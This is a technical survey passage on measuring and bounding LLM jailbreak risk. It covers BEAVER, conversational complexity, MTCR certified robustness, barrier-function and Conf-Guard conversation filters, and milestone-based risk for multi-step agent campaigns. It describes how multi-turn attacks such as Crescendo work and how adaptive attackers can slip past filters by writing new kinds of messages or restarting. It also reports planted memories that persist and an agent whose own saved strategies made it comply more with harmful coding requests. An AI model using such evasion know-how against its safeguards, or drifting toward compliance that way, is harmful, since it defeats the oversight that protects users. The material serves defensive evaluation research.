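C3LLM has two sources of randomness, the choice of queries and the target's replies, and it samples both. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, remove the second for a single prompt. Their program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token and uses them to build a tree of possible replies. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the reply is unfinished, the program extends it by every possible next token, and if it is complete, a fixed test decides whether it is acceptable.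 The bounds are

probability of replies confirmed acceptable ≤ P(acceptable) ≤ 1 − probability of replies confirmed unacceptable

Suppose we ask a model for 17 + 25. BEAVER finds that the reply "42" has a probability of 90% and "43" a probability of 4%, and stops with 6% unexplored. The probability of a correct answer is then between 90% and 96%. These limits are certain and need no confidence level, provided the test for correct answers is right. Running BEAVER for longer can only bring them closer together.

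If a rare failure never appears in the sample, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by steering the search towards harmful replies and adding up the probabilities of those it finds. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a prompt is dangerous. The method can't show that a prompt is safe because it gives no upper bound, whereas BEAVER gives both bounds.

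Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply were 2.2% to 23.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 68.4% to 90.8% for Qwen3-4B. The program took about two minutes per prompt. In the toxicity test, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled replies, with less computation. (A prompt is risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 90%.)

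BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so it works for open-weight models and for developers testing their own, but not for outsiders using an ordinary chat service. The replies in its tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. A tester could treat a fixed conversation as the prompt and bound its last reply, but covering every way the conversation might go is much harder, because even 1,000 likely replies per turn would give 1,000^4 = 10^12 possible histories before the fifth reply.

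Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two approaches to cover many prompts. They drew 300 prompts at random for each task, ran BEAVER on each prompt, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that were risky. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky.

### How much does the user have to contribute?

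C3LLM's probability depends on which conversations the tester includes and how likely each one is. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) avoids choosing a set of queries by looking at how little a user has to contribute to get a harmful reply. Its first measure, conversational length, is the total length of the user's messages. Its second, conversational complexity, is the length of the shortest program that would produce those messages given the conversation so far (their Kolmogorov complexity). A word repeated a thousand times is long but not complex, because a very short program can print it.

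For a harmful output o, the quantity of interest is the minimum over all conversations that lead to it:

MCC(o) = min K(user's messages), over conversations that produce o

If asking "Are you sure?" were enough to make a model retract a correct sum, the model's minimum complexity would be very low, even if it resisted everything else. C3LLM would miss this problem if its 100 queries did not include that question.

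No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Burden and colleagues approximate it with a language model, LLaMA-2 7B. The complexity of a message u after history h is roughly

K(u | h) ≈ −log₂ p(u | h)

where p is the probability that LLaMA-2 assigns to the message. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore counts as 10 bits. In one of their examples, the user asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is its population?" These messages have 53 characters, or 424 bits of raw text, but they are easy to predict, so their complexity should be much lower.

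Burden and colleagues also compare three made-up conversations that lead to the same harmful answer. One opens with a long fictional scenario of 2,224 bits, but its complexity is only 352. Another uses a short coded string of 128 bits, which has a complexity of 134 because LLaMA-2 can't predict it. The last is a plain two-message request of 504 bits with a complexity of 115. The researchers worry most about this one because almost anyone could write it.

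They then analysed about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from four kinds of model. The most harmful conversations tended to be slightly longer and more complex than the most harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, so complexity added little to length in this dataset. Predicting harm from both measures gave an AUROC of 0.818 for a plain language model and 0.622 for one trained on human feedback.

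| Kind of model | Simplest harmful conversation | Harmful conversations in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 43.7 bits | 1,401 |
| Context distillation (trained to act as if it had been given a safety prompt) | 52.5 bits | 6,211 |
| Trained on human feedback | 56.8 bits | 158 |
| Rejection sampling (writes several replies and returns the safest) | 73.5 bits | 22 |

The minimum is higher for the safer models, which suggests that users had to work harder to get past their defences. But these are only the simplest conversations in the dataset, and there may be simpler ones that nobody tried. The minimum of a small group also tends to be higher by chance, and the rejection sampling figure comes from only 22 conversations.

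Burden and colleagues turn complexity back into a probability by giving each conversation a weight of 2^(−complexity), so each extra bit halves the weight. Their risk score multiplies each conversation's weight by the harm done and adds up the results. By this score, the plain model is about a billion times as risky as the one with rejection sampling, and nearly all of that ratio comes from the simplest harmful conversation for each. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not favour simple messages so strongly, especially when trying to get around a safeguard.

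Evidence from ordinary use gives less support to the idea that harmful conversations are more complex. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations, analysed about 104,000 of them with a range of complexity measures, and found that jailbreaks were barely more complex than normal conversations. The 2024 study had found signs that complexity follows a power law, with a long tail of very elaborate conversations, but Creo and colleagues found no power law for any of their measures. But they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only if an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, so a Crescendo attack made of polite questions would have counted as normal.

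## MTCR: a worst-case bound against an adaptive attacker

C3LLM's upper limit on risk applies only to one distribution of conversations. With MTCR (Multi-Turn Certified Robustness), Liu and colleagues aim for a worst-case bound, which holds for every attacker in a specified class, including adaptive ones.

They define k-turn certified robustness as the lowest probability, over all allowed attackers, that every one of k turns stays safe:

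ρ_k = min over allowed attackers of P(turns 1 to k are all safe)

The class of allowed attackers is narrow. Each turn has a reference message, and the attacker may send any message within a small distance of it. In the main experiments, the limit was five single-character edits. The attacker can choose its edits in response to the conversation so far, but it can't write an entirely different message.

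Nobody can try every allowed attacker, so Liu and colleagues look for a lower bound on ρ_k. A bound of 0.36, for example, would mean the conversation has at least a 36% chance of staying safe throughout, whatever an allowed attacker does.

### The product bound

Suppose that from every safe state, and for every allowed message, the next turn is safe with a probability of at least p. The first turn is then safe with a probability of at least p. If it is, the conversation has reached another safe state, so the same limit applies to the second turn, and so on:

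P(all k turns safe) = P(turn 1 safe) × P(turn 2 safe | turn 1 safe) × … ≥ p^k

The turns don't have to be independent, because p already allows for the weakest safe state that the attacker could reach.

This bound shrinks quickly as the conversation gets longer. With p = 0.95, it is 0.95^10 = 0.60 after ten turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. At that p, a developer who wants a 90% chance of a safe conversation can allow only two turns. Guaranteeing 90% over 20 turns would require a p of about 0.995.

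The true risk may be much lower than the bound implies. In the arithmetic example from the first section, the best adaptive attacker got a retraction within two messages 32.5% of the time, so ρ_2 is 67.5%. The target's weakest safe state comes after it has conceded that language models make slips, when a contradiction works half the time. That makes p = 0.5 and the product bound only 25%. The calculation assumes the target starts in its weakest safe state, but the attacker's opening message leads there only half the time.

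### Dividing conversations into modes

Liu and colleagues try to improve the bound by grouping similar conversations into regions called modes. The target may be much safer in most modes than in its weakest state. For each mode, they estimate the lowest chance that the next turn is safe and stays in the mode. For each possible move between modes, they estimate the lowest chance that the turn is safe. Multiplying these estimates along a path through the modes gives a bound for that path, and the smallest product over all possible paths is the bound for the conversation.

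In the paper's example, p is 0.9 and the conversation has 20 turns, so the product bound is 0.9^20 = 0.122. With modes, each turn that stays in its mode is safe with a probability of at least 0.98, and each change of mode with a probability of at least 0.7. If the conversation changes mode at most three times, the bound is

0.98^17 × 0.7^3 = 0.243

or twice as high.

These inputs are slightly inconsistent, because p is the lowest chance of safety over all moves, including mode changes, so it can't be 0.9 if some mode changes are only 70% safe. With p = 0.7, the product bound would be 0.0008. If every mode change were at least 90% safe, the mode bound would be 0.52. Either correction makes the modes look more useful than the example does.

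The limit of three changes is harder to defend, because an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to exceed it. With five changes the mode bound is 0.124, barely above the product bound, and with six it falls below the product bound. The general theorem avoids this problem by covering every possible path, but those include paths where the attacker changes mode at every turn, so the advantage over the product bound can disappear.

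To find modes, Liu and colleagues turned 500 safe conversations into vectors and divided them into four groups with a standard clustering algorithm. The theorem requires the modes to cover every safe state, but each group's region ends at the 90th percentile of distance from its centre, so about a tenth of the safe conversations fall outside their own group's region. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that modes built from safe conversations may also miss the states an attacker would reach.

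### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested six models, none of them recent, on 150 harmful requests. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 7B Chat. The last two columns give the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe.

| Turns | Product bound | MTCR bound | Random edits | Escalating templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 66% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 49% | 38% |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 38% | 28% |
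| 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30% | 22% |

GPT-4o had the highest bounds, at 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. The bounds also depend heavily on how much the attacker may change. For LLaMA-2 at five turns, the bound fell from 0.49 to 0.24 when the attacker was allowed seven character edits instead of three.

The formal guarantee covers only these small edits to the reference messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover Crescendo, whose attacker writes new messages. They report that measured safety still stayed above the bound under a "Crescendo-style" attack, and suggest that the method may capture something more general. But this attack used fixed templates with random typos added, so it didn't adapt to the target's replies.

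Even for small edits, the figures aren't true worst cases. Liu and colleagues made 100 random edits per mode and used the share of safe replies as the mode's lowest chance of a safe reply. As with C3LLM's random conversations, a sample of this size can easily miss a rare attack that always works.

Certified defences often use randomised smoothing to bound the worst case. The defender runs the model on many randomly edited copies of each message and combines the answers. A theorem then limits how far any small edit to the message can change the combined answer. This guarantee applies to the combined system, so the share of safe replies to random edits doesn't give the same guarantee for the original model.

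Tests like those in the table also can't confirm a worst-case bound. They could only refute it by finding an allowed attacker that pushes safety below the bound, and random typos are a weak way to search for one.

### Two steps that don't work

Besides modes, MTCR uses a property called safety persistence. The safety margin of a state is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A target has persistence rate β if, from every safe state and for every allowed attacker, the probability is at least β that the next turn is safe and keeps a fixed fraction of the margin. By the same reasoning as before, ρ_k ≥ β^k. Liu and colleagues say this improves on the product bound when β is greater than p.

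But β can never be greater than p. A turn that is safe and keeps its margin is a safe turn, so in any state

P(safe and margin kept) ≤ P(safe)

The minimum of the left side is therefore at most the minimum of the right side, which is p. The paper's own proof uses an upper bound of 1 − β on the chance of an unsafe turn, which means p is at least β.

This undermines the paper's example of how long a conversation can safely last. The example uses β = 0.98 and p = 0.9, which allows five turns at 90% safety under persistence and one under the product bound. But if β is 0.98, p must be at least 0.98, so the product bound also allows five turns.

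For LLaMA-2, Liu and colleagues report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78. With 100 samples, an estimate near 0.78 has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance, and it can't be a real advantage.

The other problem is in the formula that combines modes with persistence. For a single path through non-overlapping modes, it is

β^k × (product of in-mode chances, each divided by β) × (product of transition chances)

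Let τ be the number of changes of mode. If the in-mode turns and the changes add up to k, there are k − τ in-mode turns, and the divisions by β cancel all but τ of the factors in β^k. The result is

combined bound for the path = β^τ × mode bound for the path

Since β is at most 1, combining the two cannot give a higher bound than modes alone. The proof first reaches exactly the mode bound, then replaces β^(k−τ) with the smaller β^k, which is valid but weakens the result.

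The paper instead reports higher figures for the combined formula than for modes alone. For LLaMA-2 at five turns, the combined formula gives 0.36 and modes alone give 0.34, and the combined figure is also higher at 10, 15 and 20 turns. With β = 0.79 and one change of mode, the combined formula should have reduced a mode bound of 0.34 to 0.27, so the two sets of figures can't both come from the stated formulas with the same inputs.

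The algorithm as printed wouldn't produce the combined figures either. It gives a value of zero to every mode that doesn't contain the starting conversation, then repeatedly takes the smallest value, so with four separate modes the combined bound is always zero. (Starting those modes at infinity would fix this.) The final step takes the larger of the combined bound and β^k, so for LLaMA-2 at five turns it would return β^k, which is 0.31.

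The product bound holds under these checks, and modes can still help when the attacker can't keep returning to the target's weak points. But the main MTCR figures need to be recalculated, using inputs that reflect the true worst case over edits.

### Why the bounds shrink

A better proof can't always stop the decay. Liu and colleagues give an example of a memoryless system in which each turn draws a new random number between 0 and 1 and is safe if the number is at most p. The attacker's messages have no effect. The chance that k turns are all safe is exactly p^k, so if a tester knows only p, no higher bound can be valid in general.

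Liu and colleagues' mode bound still decays exponentially, only more slowly, because it multiplies one number per turn, although they conclude that modes or persistence are necessary to avoid exponential decay. If every turn stays in a mode with 98% safety, the bound is 0.67 after 20 turns and 0.13 after 100.

There is also a limit from the other side. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, point out that a small chance of failure at every turn adds up, as it does with repeated tries. If an attacker has at least a 1% chance of causing a failure at every turn before the first one, the chance of at least one failure is at least 18% over 20 turns and 63% over 100. (Their TRACE trains models to refuse, and has no connection with the attacker training method of the same name.)

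They also show that good results in training on single prompts don't limit the risk in conversations. Two models can have the same training loss on those prompts while one fails at every turn of a conversation and the other never fails. To get a bound, they have to assume that the training carries over:

expected number of unsafe replies ≤ [1 − c(1 − e^(2g − Δ))] × B + L

B is the risk the original model would have at the points the conversations reach, and c is the share of that risk at points similar enough to the training examples. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful text on those examples, g is how much of that suppression may be lost in moving to a conversation, and L is any increase in risk elsewhere. With c = 0.8, Δ = 3, g = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound is 31% of B. But all these quantities come from conversations with a particular attack. A different attacker can look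 for points the training didn't cover, which lowers c and may raise L.

### When a long enough prompt always works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a more general impossibility result. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

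- α is greater than zero, however small.
- P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), its average score always stays below some negative level.
- The two components remain distinguishable. After any amount of text from P₋, the next sentence from P₋ still favours that component over the other by more than some amount d on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

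Under these assumptions, text written in the style of P₋ makes the model increasingly likely to continue in that style. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about e^d, so after n sentences the odds are roughly α/(1 − α) × e^(dn). There is therefore always a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad level, and its length in sentences is

(1/d) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

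For example, if α is one in a million, d is 2 and ε is 0.1, nine sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved component another million times rarer adds only seven. Safety training that reduces α without removing the component therefore lengthens the prompt an attacker needs but doesn't make the attack impossible. Sampling n replies and returning the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/d sentences to the prompt, or about 2.3 for 100 replies when d is 2.

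Conversations can make the attack harder because the target's early replies will probably come from the well-behaved component, and they stay in the history as evidence for it. For this case, Wolf and colleagues need further assumptions, including a limit on how strongly a good reply can favour the well-behaved component. The attacker must then add enough text to outweigh the replies. In one test on LLaMA-2, they estimated that each sentence of reply could require 1.5 sentences from the attacker, so a four-sentence refusal would take about six more sentences to overcome, plus some smaller terms. This fits the effect of refusals in the STAR experiments.

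It is less clear whether real models meet the assumptions. An ordinary language model gives some probability to every string, but that doesn't mean it contains a component that behaves badly in every context and always remains distinguishable. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components, so they fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-2 13B Chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Prompts sampled from this copy changed the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to their estimate from the theory. Adding a safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The test shows that the mechanism can work on a real model, but it covers only mild behaviours, such as disagreeableness, and one model from 2023.

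If the assumptions hold, no worst-case bound can guarantee good behaviour against messages of any content and length. A useful bound has to restrict the attacker, as MTCR does, or apply to a system with protections beyond the model itself.

### Keeping a dialogue inside a safe region

Some developers put a filter around the model and try to prove something about the filter. One approach comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep machines within safe limits. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, describe the standard version. A function b is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must choose actions that satisfy

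rate of change of b ≥ −a × b

for some positive constant a. Suppose b is the distance between two cars beyond the minimum safe gap, and a is 0.5 per second. With ten metres to spare, the gap may shrink by at most five metres per second. With two metres to spare, the limit is one metre per second, and at the edge the gap may not shrink at all. A car that starts at a safe distance therefore stays at one. Control theorists call this forward invariance.

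Tran and colleagues apply the idea inside a language model by adjusting its internal representations as it writes each token. They train the barrier on examples of safe and unsafe text, and note that their guarantees depend on whether the learned barrier matches the intended definition of safety.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply it to whole conversations. Their filter works in three steps:

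1. An embedding model turns the user's new message into a vector u.
2. A small neural network takes u and the filter's current state x and predicts how the judge would score the reply. The filter calculates h(x, u), the predicted probability of a harmful score minus that of the most likely safe score.
3. If h(x, u) + η is zero or more, the filter blocks the message. Otherwise the target receives it, and another network updates the filter's state. The threshold η controls how cautious the filter is.

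The barrier function is the worst prediction over every possible next message:

φ(x) = max_u h(x, u) + η

If φ(x) is negative, no next message should lead to a harmful reply from state x. Hu and colleagues prove that the dialogue stays safe if, at every turn, φ is negative and would stay negative after any message the user could send.

Checking this condition would require searching all possible messages. Hu and colleagues instead assume that the messages they observe, which come from three known attacks including Crescendo and ActorAttack, are the worst ones. An adaptive attacker can break this assumption by writing a new kind of message. The filter will still score it, but the attack succeeds if the network predicts a safe reply and the target gives a harmful one. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only the network's predictions, not the target's replies.

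The filter also updates its state from the user's messages alone. It is trained to predict the target's replies, but it doesn't take the real ones as input. In the arithmetic example, its state would be the same whether the target had conceded that slips happen or insisted that 42 was correct. The adaptive attacker can base its next message on the target's actual reply.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the filter made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 56.5% to 26.0%, and ActorAttack's fell from 60.0% to 3.5%. If the conditions of the proof had held and the predictions had been right, both rates would have fallen to zero. The stricter setting also blocked many ordinary questions. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.0% to 46.7%. A milder setting kept accuracy at 64.5%, but Crescendo succeeded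 36% of the time, twice as often as under the stricter setting.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the filter separately on Llama 3.1 8B with seven attacks. (This is a third method called TRACE, which trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before it answers.) The filter lowered the average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but its effect varied widely:

| Attack | No defence | Barrier filter |
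|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |

Miah and colleagues compared the filter with their own defence, which averaged 14.5% and had no formal guarantee. Still, the X-Teaming results show that the filter may do little against an attack it wasn't trained on, and Crescendo often succeeded even though the filter's developers had included it in training.

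### Conf-Guard: stopping a set share of attacks

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how accurately the filter recognizes harm. The filter scores the conversation after each turn, with lower scores for more suspicious conversations, and ends it when the score falls to a threshold λ. The score can come from any existing jailbreak classifier. The paper also uses the distance between the latest turn and a collection of harmless ones as a score, on the theory that unusual text is more likely to be an attack.

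To set λ, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into a guarantee about new cases. They collect n malicious conversations and mark where each first produces a harmful reply. They then choose the lowest threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share of attacks they want to stop. With 60 conversations and γ = 0.9, (n + 1)γ is 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of them.

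Each conversation has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time. If a new attack is the same kind of conversation as the 60 old ones, its lowest threshold is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when all the thresholds are sorted from lowest to highest. The chosen threshold is at least as high as the 55th lowest of the 60 old ones, so it stops the new attack with a probability of at least 55/61, or about 90.2%. Ties can only raise this probability.

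This works even if the classifier is poor, but the filter may then have to end many harmless conversations. The number of examples, n, must also be at least 19 for γ = 0.95 and at least 999 for γ = 0.999. With fewer examples, the only threshold that satisfies the rule ends every conversation before it starts.

Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting and found no violations of the guarantee. When they set the filter to end 5% of harmless conversations, 3.8% of attacks by GPT-4.1 on GPT-5 still succeeded. With messages from human red-teamers and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 19.8% succeeded, rising to 47.2% when the target was instructed to be more compliant. Reaching 95% protection in the two Gemini cases would mean ending more than 5% of harmless conversations.

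The guarantee requires the old and new conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so the attacker can adapt to each reply. The assumption holds if a developer picks red-teamers at random from the same fixed pool, both to set the threshold and for later attacks, whatever strategy each red-teamer uses.

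Conf-Guard's bound can fail once attackers adapt to the filter. An attacker who learns which messages end a conversation can write new ones that score as harmless, producing conversations unlike those used to set λ. The bound is distributional, in the previous section's terms, so it is not guaranteed to hold for these conversations. Zhang and colleagues tried a milder version of this shift by setting the threshold with some attack strategies and testing it on others. The filter met its target in most cases, but not all. They name new jailbreak techniques as one of the method's main limitations.

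The guarantee also applies to each new conversation separately, so an attacker who can restart after every interruption has a chance greater than 1 − γ of getting through.

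## Clean sheets: how saved progress changes what failed tests prove

When an attacker can keep trying, the relevant risk is that of a whole campaign, a long series of attempts at the same task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a "clean sheet", a test record with no successes, proves about a campaign. The answer depends on how much progress the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

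The paper is about AI agents that might carry out dangerous multi-step tasks, such as setting up their own infrastructure. Complete successes may be so rare that a tester never sees one, so Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024. It divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. For each milestone, the tester sets up the situation as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones, then runs the agent several times from there.

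A conversation can have milestones too. In the arithmetic example, suppose the attacker needs four concessions from the model in order: that language models make mistakes, that this model makes them, that its answer to 17 + 25 might be wrong, and that it is wrong. With each message, the attacker tries to get the next concession.

Under full reset, any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, as when someone opens a new conversation after every refusal. Under full retention, the attacker loses only the failed attempt, as when Crescendo rolls back after a refusal.

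### Two approximations

Suppose there are k milestones, each attempt succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and the budget is B attempts.

Under full reset, the attacker needs k successes in a row. Such a run can start at any of B − k + 1 places, and each possible run has a probability of p^k. When success is rare, we can add these up with little error:

P(completion) ≈ (B − k + 1) × p^k ≈ Bp^k

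Under full retention, any k successes will do, however many failures come between them. There are B!/(k!(B − k)!) ways to choose which attempts succeed, or roughly B^k/k! when B is large, so

P(completion) ≈ (Bp)^k/k!

Both approximations need a large B and a small p. The first also needs Bp^k to be close to zero, and the second needs Bp to be close to zero, which is a much stricter condition.

With k = 4, p = 0.001 and B = 100, the attacker's chance of success under full reset is 100 × 0.001^4 = 10^−10, or one in ten billion. Under full retention it is 0.1^4/24, or about 4 × 10^−6, which is roughly 42,000 times as high. (The exact formula gives 3.6 × 10^−6.) On average, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts per milestone under full retention, or 4,000 in total, compared with about a trillion under full reset.

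With 10,000 attempts, Bp is 10 and the second formula gives 417, which can't be a probability. The true chance of completion is about 99% under full retention and about one in 100 million under full reset.

### What forty failures prove

The formula behind C3LLM's upper limit for 50 harmless conversations also applies here. After 40 failed attempts it still allows, with 97.5% confidence, any value of p up to

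1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to four milestones with ten failures at each. They aim to keep the chance that the agent completes the task during the campaign at or below 1%. Under full reset, (B − 3) × 0.0881^4 stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Under full retention, the same test results allow only ten attempts, because the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after 11. Some milestones may be harder than others, but both calculations assume equal probabilities, which is the worst case.

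A computer-assisted proof raises the full-reset figure slightly, to 185 attempts, and the researchers show that their rule can't certify more than that.

The forty failures come from a real evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues gave two Gemini 1.0 models a task called "Implement paper". Each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. They put the chance that one complete run succeeds below 1 in 2,700, but gave no guarantee for a campaign. Both Gemini models are now old. The new figures hold only if the campaign is modeled correctly.

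More testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. The table shows the largest budget that a clean sheet supports, at the same 1% target and 97.5% confidence.

| Failures at each of four milestones | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 attempts | 6 attempts |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the largest p consistent with the record. Under full reset, this divides p^4 by about 16, so the budget can grow by nearly that factor. Under full retention, the budget at most doubles, so the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the length of the campaign. Certifying a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests in total under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

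### Checkpoints, and where to test

Many tasks save progress at some milestones but not others. The checkpoints divide the task into segments, and a failure sends the agent back to the start of its current segment. To finish, the agent needs one unbroken run through each segment. If there are a segments, the number of ways to place these runs within the budget is (B − k + a)!/(a!(B − k)!), which gives

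P(completion) ≤ (B − k + a)!/(a!(B − k)!) × p^k ≈ B^a × p^k/a!

This is the full-reset formula with one segment and the full-retention formula with k segments. In the example with 100 attempts, one checkpoint halfway through raises the risk from 10^−10 to about 5 × 10^−9.

In longer campaigns, the position of the checkpoint also matters. A segment with m milestones takes about 1/p^m attempts to complete. Suppose a campaign has four milestones, p is still 0.001, and the budget is a million attempts. If the checkpoint comes after the third milestone, the first segment takes about a billion attempts and the second about 1,000. An agent that completes the first segment early enough will almost certainly complete the second, so the chance of finishing both within the budget is about 10^6 × 0.001^3 = 0.1%. If the checkpoint comes after the second milestone, each segment takes about a million attempts,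 and the chance of finishing both is about 26%.

This also determines where to test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a segment "active" if completing it within the budget is unlikely and "free" if completing it is nearly certain. Tests on a free segment barely lower the bound. They prove that when the risk is small and the budget is large, any efficient test plan must divide nearly all its tests equally among the milestones of the active segments.

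Dividing tests equally among the four milestones gives the lowest bound on the risk, which is the product of the milestone probabilities. If a record has n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ failures at the milestones, the largest product it allows is roughly proportional to 1/(n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₄). With ten failed tests at each milestone, the denominator is 10,000. Moving five tests from each of two milestones to the other two reduces it to 5 × 5 × 15 × 15 = 5,625, so the bound is almost 1.8 times as high for the same number of tests.

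Some segments fall between active and free. For example, if the last milestone has its own segment and takes about half the budget to pass, it should get about half as many tests as each milestone in the active three-step segment.

Steps that always succeed, such as a harmless opening question, can reduce the amount of testing needed. Under full reset, an attacker must repeat the opening after every failure, which uses up an attempt each time. In one six-step example, the first step and the last two always succeed. Counting the attempts spent on these steps lowers the number of failures a tester needs from 78 to 63, for a 1% risk over 100 attempts.

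The tester has to choose the segments, the number of tests and the passing rule before seeing any results. A tester who chose them afterwards, or certified a record that contains a success, would have to calculate the error rate separately.

### A cap that must hold after every history

The bounds hold even if attempts aren't independent, so they cover agents that adapt, remember earlier attempts or get help from a user. They assume that the agent can't skip milestones or reach the goal another way. They also assume that, whatever has happened before, the next attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability at most p, where p is the success probability for that milestone in tests from the prepared state.

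Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this link between test and deployment the transport assumption, but don't test it. Liu and colleagues needed a similar limit in every safe state, although their product bound covers a fixed number of turns and has no milestones or resets.

A counterexample in the paper shows that a cap on the average success rate isn't enough. A task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress, and the budget is two attempts. A hidden factor decides the outcome in advance. With probability r every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. For example, a service might quietly give 1% of its users a version of the model without safeguards.

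A tester who starts a fresh campaign for each test will measure a success rate of r at both milestones. The model multiplies these rates, so if r is 1%, it predicts a completion rate of r^2, or 1 in 10,000. The true rate is r, or 1 in 100, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

Alternative routes have caused errors in practice. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with complete runs on ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. When a run counted only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the success rate because the agents had found solutions that the milestones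 left out.

This is a serious obstacle to using the method on conversations, because an attacker can usually pursue a goal in many ways. The trained attackers described earlier often succeeded with their first message. Ten failures at each step of one planned escalation would provide no evidence about those attacks.

Prepared states can also differ from the ones an agent reaches by itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of an earlier task was out of date. They succeeded 88% of the time when given a hand-written history in which the agent had checked its result, but only 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves. If the harm came from the agent succeeding, a test using the hand-written history would have overestimated it, which is a safe mistake. But if the harm came from the agent failing, the test would have missed most of it, because agents failed only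 about a fifth as often with the hand-written history.

### Saved memories and changing weights

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't apply their model to chat memories or test-time training, so extending it to persistent state is an inference. The extension suggests two separate dangers: persistent state can save an attacker's progress, and it can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

An attacker who can rewind the transcript keeps all their progress, even against a model with fixed weights and no memory. Saved progress matters more for an ordinary user who can't rewind and has to start again after a refusal. If the assistant has stored a note that it makes arithmetic slips, the next conversation may begin with the first two concessions already made, so the note acts as a checkpoint. *Hidden in Memory* shows that a planted memory can persist after the conversation in which it was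 planted.

Changed weights can also preserve progress. In the service that Feng and colleagues study, changes to the adapter carry over from turn to turn within a session, so clearing the transcript alone would not be a full reset.

Learning creates a different problem, because it can raise p above its cap. In the model, a failed attempt never raises the next one's chance of success above the limit set by the tests. But a refused query can still change an adapter, so a target might become easier to attack after a series of refusals. Failed attempts on a fresh copy of the target wouldn't put an upper limit on the risk from the changed one.

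Memories can have this effect without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent write down strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Its attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful coding requests then rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. As an illustration, suppose the success probability at each of four milestones also rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Even under full reset, the chance of completing the task within 100 attempts would rise from about one in eight million to about 16%.

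A rising success rate doesn't prove that the cap no longer holds, since a longer campaign also allows more tries. In robotics, *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by comparing one long session with the best of three short sessions that have the same total budget.

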